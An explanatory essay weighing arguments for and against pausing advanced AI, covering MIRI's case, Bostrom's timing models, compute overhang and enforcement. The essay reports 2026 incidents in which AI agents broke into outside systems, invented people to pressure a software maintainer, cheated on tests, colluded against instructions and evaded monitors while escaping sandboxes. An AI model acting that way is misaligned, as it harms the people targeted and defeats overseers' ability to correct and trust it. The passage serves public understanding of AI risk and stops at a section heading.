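People who want to pause advanced AI argue that nobody knows what the next generation of AI models will do, and that people may not recover if they find out by building one. By contrast, the governments that suspended nuclear tests in 1958 knew what a bomb would do. The best-known statement of the case for a pause is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They predict that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers argue more cautiously that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

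Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers cannot predict what a new model will do.
2. They cannot verify what it is aiming at.
3. AI may soon be so capable that people can no longer correct it.
4. The resulting harm could be irreversible.
5. More time would improve the odds of avoiding that harm.

If all five claims are true, developers should stop before they build such an AI and resume only when they know how to make it safe. The case depends heavily on the claims that people might lose the ability to correct AI and that the harm might be permanent, because makers of many other products fix unexpected problems after release. Without the claim about time, this would be an argument for a ban rather than a pause.

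### Predicting what a model will do

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. AI developers instead run an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Researchers can link some patterns in the weights to particular ideas, but they cannot use these patterns to predict how a model will act in a situation unlike its training.

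Developers can usually tell that a larger training run will produce a better model on average. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that developers are much worse at predicting which new things the model will do.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could break into a simulated computer network. The researchers ran the test 122 times with seven models, leaving the internet connected and turning off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer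 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The test was unusually permissive, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions implied that no legitimate solution existed. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds when the instructions were correct. The researchers had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and they write that the agents misbehaved "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". Their surprise is good evidence for the premise, because AISI's job is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models.

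Developers can measure this behaviour once they know to look for it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But developers probably cannot test for a failure that nobody has seen.

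### Verifying what it aims at

Surprises would matter less if developers could verify that a model was trying to do what they wanted. MIRI's researchers point out that nobody can give an AI a goal by adjusting its weights by hand. Developers instead reward the behaviour they want and hope that the model's aims match.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard way of training models on human judgments and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures published in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

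OpenAI's agents did something like this in the incident that led the company to pause some of its training. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models that it meant to keep off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, mainly to look for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

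Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages and divided up the work, and some dropped their own tasks to gain access that might help the group. Others refused to take part. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, then went ahead after another agent told it to.

The agents were trying to get a test result, and nothing in this record suggests a plan against humanity. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Those are large exceptions, but the agents still gathered access and helpers in order to cheat on a test, so an AI could start doing the same without being hostile to people.

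A model's answers to questions about harm can mislead developers about what it will do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models.

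### Keeping the ability to correct it

People can correct an AI only if they notice that something is wrong while they can still act. OpenAI had the means to notice in July but did not use them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant. The company did not investigate fully until after an alert on 19 July.

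OpenAI also had programs that read models' written reasoning and flag misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. When OpenAI reran the test with the settings it uses for ChatGPT, models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems. So for today's models, the failure was largely that OpenAI did not use safeguards that work.

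Safeguards that rely on reading a model's reasoning may be getting weaker. Models often work through hard problems in writing, which monitors can read, but in December 2026 AISI reported that newer models need to do this less. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier models AISI had tested could solve only six-minute problems.

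AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running AI, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandboxes, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These tests measured what models can do when told to, with their safeguards off, and AISI gave no figures for how often they hide things in ordinary use.

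AI is doing more of the work of building AI. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026 that this trend could greatly speed up progress in 2027, and that there is no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control much stronger models. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 percent in February.

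AISI's leaders think that even partial automation of AI research is dangerous. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss may carry over into the next generation of models. The leaders admit that they don't know when or how much progress will speed up, that shortages of computing power or data could slow it, and that many of their figures are the companies' own estimates. The evidence therefore supports the claim that progress may speed up soon, but not a specific date.

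### Which failures had people foreseen?

People had foreseen most of what went wrong in 2026, at least in outline. Researchers have known for a decade that AI systems cheat. OpenAI has described a game-playing agent that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing a boat race. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chance to read models' reasoning might not last. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to describe how people might lose the ability to oversee AI.

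| Event in 2026 | What people had foreseen | What they had not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Cheating on tasks | Large-scale cooperation between agents with separate tasks |
| AISI's July test | Deception in pursuit of a goal, mostly as a theory | How far an agent would go against real people |
| AISI's December finding | That monitoring would become harder | How quickly it would happen |

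OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training agents in teams, and that the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

All of these risks were known. As with Ellul's oil tankers, only the timing and severity of the accident were a surprise. This strengthens the case for a pause, which is most useful when people can identify the danger and work on it. But foresight was not enough. OpenAI knew that models cheat, had monitors that could have caught these agents, and saw the early signs. A pause would therefore help only if companies used the extra time to work on the dangers.

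### Harm that nobody can undo

OpenAI and AISI could repair most of the damage from July. OpenAI rebuilt the systems involved and locked away the model mainly responsible, and AISI worked with the website that hosted the software project to remove what the agent had left behind.

MIRI's researchers accept that humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including wars, terrorism and mass unemployment. They single out loss of control because an AI powerful enough to take power from people permanently could also stop them from repairing the damage. It might kill people deliberately, for instance to prevent them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival.

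Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stresses that they don't think safe superintelligence is impossible, and even want people to build it in the coming decades. They compare the problem to early aviation, whose pioneers jumped off hills and sometimes died until somebody designed a plane that people could control, but they think people may get only one try with superintelligence.

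Whether they are right depends partly on how fast AI improves. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can learn from many small failures before a fatal one becomes possible. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, another review, traces the book's basic story, in which an AI improves itself so rapidly that its values change beyond recognition, to blogs and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008. Progress since then has been fast but has come through many successive models, which gives developers more practice than they would have had in that story.

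Practice on weaker models may still mislead researchers. An AI's good behavior while people can stop it is little evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't. AISI found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so the problem already exists on a much smaller scale.

Nobody can measure the chance of a permanent loss of control. In a 2023 survey that MIRI's researchers cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Christiano thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

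These estimates are opinions, but the argument doesn't depend on a precise number, because even a small chance of extinction can outweigh large benefits. MIRI's researchers add that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than extinction from AI and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong reason to be unhappy with the present course, but it justifies a halt only if a halt would lower the risk.

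### What more time could do

MIRI's researchers think people need time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for one lasting decades, which governments could end early. They would also use the time to work on other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

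Some people think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon do the alignment research itself. MIRI's researchers reply that an AI capable enough to solve the alignment problem may itself be dangerous. This is already a practical concern, because companies use AI for much of their research, but nobody yet knows whether an AI can be both safe and capable enough to solve the problem.

OpenAI's response to the July incident is modest evidence that time helps. By late August the company had isolated its test systems better and begun requiring automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These are improvements, but they fix failures that had already happened.

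One difficulty with the argument is that researchers would have to study models like today's during a pause. If lessons from weak models don't carry over to superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, years of testing weak models won't prove that a strong one is safe. The extra time would help only if it led to a better understanding of how models work inside and why training gives them the aims it does. Researchers may well achieve this, since they can now examine far more capable models than they could a few years ago, but nobody can promise it by a given date.

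Waiting and pausing later would let researchers learn from stronger models first. MIRI's researchers reject this mainly because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a plan to stop just in time may stop too late. Their other reasons concern how much harder a halt would be to maintain:

- Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as the training of new ones, which is much more intrusive.
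- A model that can do AI research might find better algorithms, which would make up for limits on computing power.
- The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years, a developer would need only about 1/243 as much, and more people could do it in secret.
- Specialised AI chips would spread to more places, and governments might build hidden facilities.

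This is the Collingridge dilemma, with unusually clear reasons why acting late is harder. The other half of the dilemma, that people who act early know less about the technology, applies too. If developers had stopped in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked them to, researchers would know much less about how capable agents cheat and cooperate. Christiano draws a more moderate conclusion than MIRI. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, so that when stopping matters most, they have the security, risk management and government oversight they need to do it.

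### Is AI a normal technology?

Some critics argue that AI is unlikely to escape correction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will have large effects. But they expect people to manage these as they managed the effects of cars and aircraft, through regulation, liability and gradual improvements in safety.

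Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then showed that it would not.

They also argue that nobody would give an AI power over anything important until it had proved reliable in smaller tasks. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" because advances in AI also help people detect it. They think the main defences should lie outside the model, such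 as secure computer systems and screening by firms that sell biological materials.

The events of 2026 support part of this. AISI's agent failed because a human maintainer read and rejected its code, an ordinary outside defence. Both incidents happened in tests, and the organisations responded by redesigning the tests, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The hundredfold effect of OpenAI's normal settings also suggests control can work without perfect alignment.

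But this argument assumes that an AI has to earn its access to important systems. Agents at OpenAI gained access to Hugging Face without permission, before any customer had used the main model involved and when there was no plan to release it. Slow adoption by businesses does not protect against a model that can do damage from inside a laboratory. Tests are also a weaker filter if models behave differently when people are watching.

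The asteroid comparison has a similar weakness. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without bringing it any closer, but if the only way to learn whether superintelligence is dangerous is to build it, the test itself creates the risk. If researchers can learn enough from weaker systems, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is sensible. Much of the disagreement about a pause is over whether they can, and the evidence so far covers only systems weaker than those that MIRI fears.

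Other critics doubt that people can rely on defence and control. MIRI's researchers expect at least one dangerous technology, possibly biological weapons, to be cheap to use and too hard to defend against. Even if defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits and that people can control AI well enough without aligning it.

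Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recommends making society more resilient instead of imposing drastic restrictions. According to Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher who disagrees with them, they object that such restrictions act on anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limit the freedom of people who did not cause the harm, and bypass normal government.

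The complaint that a pause relies on anticipated harms is weak here, because people can only anticipate a harm that nobody would survive. The complaint that a pause would limit freedom is fair, because it would stop many researchers who have done nothing wrong. A pause might bypass normal government, depending on how it came about, but a law that a parliament debated and passed would not.

### Machines that might suffer

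Another argument for a moratorium is that conscious AI might suffer, even if people could switch it off at any moment. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears that machines could suffer, perhaps in enormous numbers, before people understand what consciousness and suffering are. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2050. The experts disagreed about a moratorium until 2040 but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare and might also make AI safer. Opponents feared that it would delay building safety measures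 into these systems, or that the first conscious machines would then appear when more was at stake. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the subject seriously, so the slight lean is weak evidence of what experts in general think. The experts also thought that the first such minds would most likely be machine-learning systems, the kind that companies already build, and they disagreed about whether anyone would create them on purpose. A halt limited to research that aims at consciousness would miss any that arose by accident, but one that covered every project with some chance of producing them might stop much the same work as a pause on frontier AI.

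## What are the strongest objections to pausing AI?

People who think superintelligence could kill everyone can still oppose a pause, because a pause has drawbacks and dangers of its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the first academics to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously, and he still does. But in 2026 he argued that people now alive might do better to accept a large risk than to wait a long time for a smaller one.

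### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom's earlier work supports patience. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimated that if humanity could settle the galaxies around it, with only ten billion people for each star, every second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of ten million years would waste at most about one percent of the time available. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore accept that delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by a single percentage point. By the same arithmetic, a 50-year halt to AI would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by one part in 20 million.

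He qualified this for people who hold a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. He argued that they should care about safety, but also about whether people now alive will live long enough to benefit.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to build superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing if people manage to align it. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

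In his simplest model, people launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years of life. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it offers 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years on average, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent, so the 97 percent figure comes mostly from the assumed 1,400 years.

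The next model allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch, and safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. People should launch when the risk has fallen to:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the answer is about 19 percent. At that level of risk, another year of work would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die during that year who would have been saved by an immediate launch.

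These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for this model:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

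Delays are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it achieves nothing, because waiting is pointless. They are longest when the pace of research is between these extremes. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If they discount future years by 3 percent annually, a 50 percent risk that never falls becomes too high to accept at all. If they also think life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, that risk becomes acceptable again.

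In a later version of the model, the AI doesn't exist yet, and safety research speeds up sharply once it does, because researchers can study the actual system. The best plan is then usually to build it quickly and pause before using it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the AI is five years away and research removes a tenth of the risk each year until it arrives, the best pause after arrival is about four months for an initial risk of 20 percent and four and a half years for an initial risk of 95 percent.

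This is a serious argument, but Bostrom's basic model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the population. The rate is that low because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, and a tenth of the risk removed each year, people should wait until the risk is down to about 6 percent instead of 19. That threshold would rise slowly as they aged. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, as many AI researchers do, would then wait a few years instead of not at all.

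In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. He thinks hardly anyone would accept a 20 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or even a 1 percent chance, in return for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

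In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view "all-things-considered". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and notes that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. That is true, but a government can spend little on future people and still care whether there are any. Another participant pointed out that a launch could end in something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. That risk would make launching less attractive even to people who think only of themselves.

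Even someone who counts future generations has a reason not to wait forever, because another disaster could end humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs that danger against the danger of launching AI too early. In Bostrom's account of the model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI by no more than the risk of another such disaster that year. If that risk were 0.1 percent a year, people would wait until the yearly improvement in AI safety fell to about a tenth of a percentage point. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to take even larger risks.

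The sick and the old have the strongest claim against a pause. Bostrom says that they, and people whose lives are poor or miserable, should generally want superintelligence earlier than the young and comfortable. The best answer to them is to keep providing benefits by other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal, would let people keep using today's AI, which can contribute to medicine without the training of larger models. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In the example of an AI that is five years away, with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.1 if death rates have already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence. But nobody can promise that such medicine will arrive in time for a patient who has two years to live.

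### What piles up while training stops

All these models assume that AI gets safer during a pause. But it could become more dangerous if the chips and ideas for a much stronger AI accumulate and developers use them all at once when the pause ends. People call this a hardware overhang, or more broadly a compute overhang.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the stock of usable chips grew at the same rate, training runs could be about 1.6 times as large after a six-month freeze on training, and 6.3 times as large after a two-year freeze.

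The estimate covers new chips, not all the chips in use. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time and few chips wear out. Epoch AI has published other measures, which make the overhang somewhat larger:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Room for growth after 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 6.3× |
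| All AI computing capacity, over the latest year | 2.6× | 1.6× | 6.8× |
| All AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.8× | 10.9× |
| The largest single data centre | 3.3× | 1.8× | 10.8× |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the third from its *AI chip production* and the fourth from its *AI data centers*, which found that the record for one site doubles every seven months.

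The arithmetic also assumes that factories keep making chips as before and that the largest training run after the freeze uses the same share of the world's chips as the largest one before it. Either assumption could be wrong. A company that can't train new models might buy fewer chips. On the other hand, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that most of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, so a developer in a hurry might rent a larger share of it.

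Training runs would also grow without a pause. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers would reach 1.6 times today's level in less than four months and 6.3 times in about 14. A freeze on training would therefore still delay the largest runs, because developers would make up only a little over half of the lost time once it ended.

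The main worry is a sudden jump when a pause ends. Without a pause, developers and everyone else see each intermediate model and learn from its failures, as they did in 2026. After a freeze, developers might skip several of these models. But a developer that released one new generation a year at the usual pace would already be taking fivefold steps. The 1.6-fold jump after a six-month freeze would be smaller than that, and the jump after a two-year freeze would be slightly larger.

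Better algorithms would make the jump after a pause larger. MIRI's researchers estimate that the computing needed for a given ability has been falling threefold a year. If that continued, a two-year freeze would leave room for a jump of about 57 times in effective computing, or roughly one and a half ordinary years of progress at once. A five-year freeze that stopped only training would leave room for training runs 100 times larger, even before counting better algorithms. The objection is therefore weak against a short pause but serious against a long one that lets chipmaking and research continue.

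A halt on chip production would leave little new hardware to release when the pause ended, because the stock of chips would stay the same or shrink as old ones failed. It would also have serious drawbacks, since the same chips run the AI that people already use. MIRI proposes a middle course in which governments would locate existing chips, track new ones, keep all large groups of them in monitored buildings, and restrict research on better algorithms. This would prevent anyone from using the overhang while the agreement lasted. But if the agreement collapsed, its members could use the chips all at once, as the Soviet Union used its preparations for nuclear tests in 1961.

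Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, so the overhang is mainly a problem for halts that end abruptly or by accident.

### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, made the best-known early case that a pause would hurt safety. In her September 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that alignment research depends on feedback from real systems, because researchers improve their methods by trying them on capable models and seeing how they fail. Before such models existed, researchers had mostly theorised, and she thought a pause would slow the useful work that had begun since.

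Research since then has supported much of Belrose's argument. The kind of models whose written reasoning researchers now monitor barely existed when she wrote her essay. No one could have discovered the misconduct of OpenAI's agents or Mythos 5 by studying the models of 2023, because those models could not reliably carry out long tasks.

Bostrom builds a similar idea into his model as a "safety windfall". He assumes that once AGI exists (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work that people can), researchers remove risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months. The rate then falls to 25 percent for a year, 5 or 10 percent for five years, and finally 2 percent. The first two stages together remove almost half the risk in 16 months.

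These rates are guesses, and they largely determine his advice. The recommended pause is repeatedly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the points at which the assumed rate drops. A reader can reasonably accept that research goes faster with the real system available without believing that the best pause is any of those lengths. Following his advice also requires someone to recognise the right moment to stop, and MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could.

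Belrose's argument is more persuasive against an early halt than against one today, because a pause on building stronger models would now give researchers more time to study the strongest existing ones. AISI ran its alarming test of Mythos 5 in July 2026 and was already testing Mythos 5.2 by December. Researchers who are always moving on to the next model may understand none of them well. Outsiders would not be far behind. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by only six or seven months.

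The argument that researchers need stronger models to learn how to make AI safe also has no natural stopping point. It applies at every stage, including the one at which the next model could no longer be corrected. At some point researchers must either learn enough from models that cannot do irreversible harm or go ahead without knowing how to make the next one safe.

A badly drafted halt could still do the damage Belrose feared. MIRI's proposal would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used and, by Epoch AI's estimate, one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. Researchers could continue to study existing models, but they could not train a new one above the limit to test whether a different method gave it better aims, which is the sort of understanding they would need most. An exemption for such experiments would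 help, though other developers could try to use it as cover for building more capable models.

Another objection is that if an early pause ends and nothing bad has happened, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one, when it could matter more. Bostrom adds that unheeded calls for a pause can discredit the people who made them. This has not obviously happened so far. The 2023 call for a six-month pause failed, but OpenAI still halted some of its own training three years later.

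### Who would hold the power to stop

Somebody would have to enforce a pause, and the power to stop everyone else's AI development could itself be dangerous. Bostrom fears that a strong enough system of control could push the world toward totalitarianism.

MIRI's proposal gives some grounds for this fear. The United States and China would start as the only members of the council that runs the agreement. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many universities and medium-sized firms. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and officials would interview researchers to check that they were not doing forbidden research. Governments would put pressure on countries that refused to join, including through sanctions. The proposal's four drafters admit that it "creates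 some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think this risk is greater on the present course.

Some evidence supports their judgment. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. If the technology is as powerful as both sides believe, whoever controls the first superintelligence may hold more power than any inspector. International inspectors have also monitored nuclear material for decades without gaining much control over ordinary life. Limits on AI chips are similar, because the chips are expensive, specialised and made by a few firms.

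Limits on research are harder to defend than limits on chips. Chips are physical, but an algorithm can be a page of mathematics, and a government that can question scientists about their ideas could use that power for other purposes. MIRI's researchers want the restrictions to be narrow, but officials would decide which research they covered, and people have disagreed badly about the same question in the American rules on dangerous biological research.

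A pause with an exception for the armed forces might be worse than either a full pause or none. Bostrom warns that it would push research from civilian to military laboratories, where there is more interest in destructive uses and less outside scrutiny, and that it could make coups easier. Such exceptions are common, and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding had one. People who support a pause partly to prevent a concentration of power therefore have good reason to insist that it apply to governments as well as companies.

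### Work that moves out of sight

Looser enforcement has the opposite danger, that the work continues where fewer people can see it. Bostrom expects that without tight global control, the least scrupulous developers and the least cooperative states would be the ones to carry on.

Trade in AI chips suggests that people evade controls when the reward is large. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap is indirect evidence, since trade records also disagree for other reasons. If the figure is right, it is large enough to matter, but less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a single data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic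 in Indiana. Evading controls also doesn't necessarily mean hiding the machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their machines, but found that this had not reduced the coverage of its data.

Losing openness would matter even if the hidden projects were small. The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in partly because OpenAI published an account of it, which also helps other developers avoid the same mistakes. People running an illegal project would have strong reasons to conceal an accident, and outside researchers could not test their models. A secret project would probably also have fewer safety staff.

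One objection is that some developers would continue in secret during a pause. The usual reply is that secrecy would slow them down, because they would have to work with fewer chips and couldn't recruit openly or sell one model to pay for the next. A pause would therefore still gain time. This reply is convincing while frontier models need enormous data centres, but it weakens each year that the computing they need falls. How well outsiders could find a hidden project and whether rivals would use a pause to take the lead are separate questions.

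Bostrom's preferred kind of pause avoids many of these problems because it needs no inspectors and nobody has to hide. A company ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to take extra precautions, then stop waiting when they catch up. But he notes that the leaders are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short. In his model, a short pause is enough only if the windfall is real.

### A pause that never ends

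Temporary halts can outlast the reasons for them. Bostrom describes two ways this might happen to AI. Officials might postpone the launch out of fear each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps saying "not yet". The decision might also always fall to people healthy enough to wait a few decades, and their successors would feel the same way when those decades had passed.

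The history of moratoriums partly supports the fear that a pause on AI would never end. The halts on commercial whaling and on federal funding for research on human fertilisation far outlasted their original purpose, but those on recombinant DNA and nuclear tests did not. The halts that dragged on mostly covered work with few powerful supporters, whereas AI is backed by some of the world's richest companies. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single actor or international body controlled the timing.

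The harm from a permanent halt depends on how much of a good future requires superintelligence. *Astronomical Waste* implies that an extremely long delay is acceptable but a permanent one is a catastrophe, because Bostrom defines existential risk to include anything that permanently and drastically cuts humanity's potential. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction by five percentage points but has a 10 percent chance of never ending. If a world without superintelligence would lose most of what the future could hold, the expected loss is more than five points and the pause does more harm than good. If it would lose only a quarter, the expected loss is 2.5 points and the pause is worthwhile.

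People who fear extinction more than stagnation reply that a later generation can lift a halt, but nobody can reverse extinction. That is a good reason to err toward stopping too long, provided that later generations remain free to change course. Enforcement strong enough to hold everywhere might take that freedom away, so the tight global control that would best prevent secret work also carries the highest risk of a permanent halt.

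## Which AI pauses have been proposed, and has anyone paused?

No AI pause has lasted long enough to show whether a pause would become permanent, as some fear. The best-known proposal, in 2023, was for a six-month pause, and no company adopted it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their own training for days or weeks at a time, and their leaders began asking for rules that would slow everyone.

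### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

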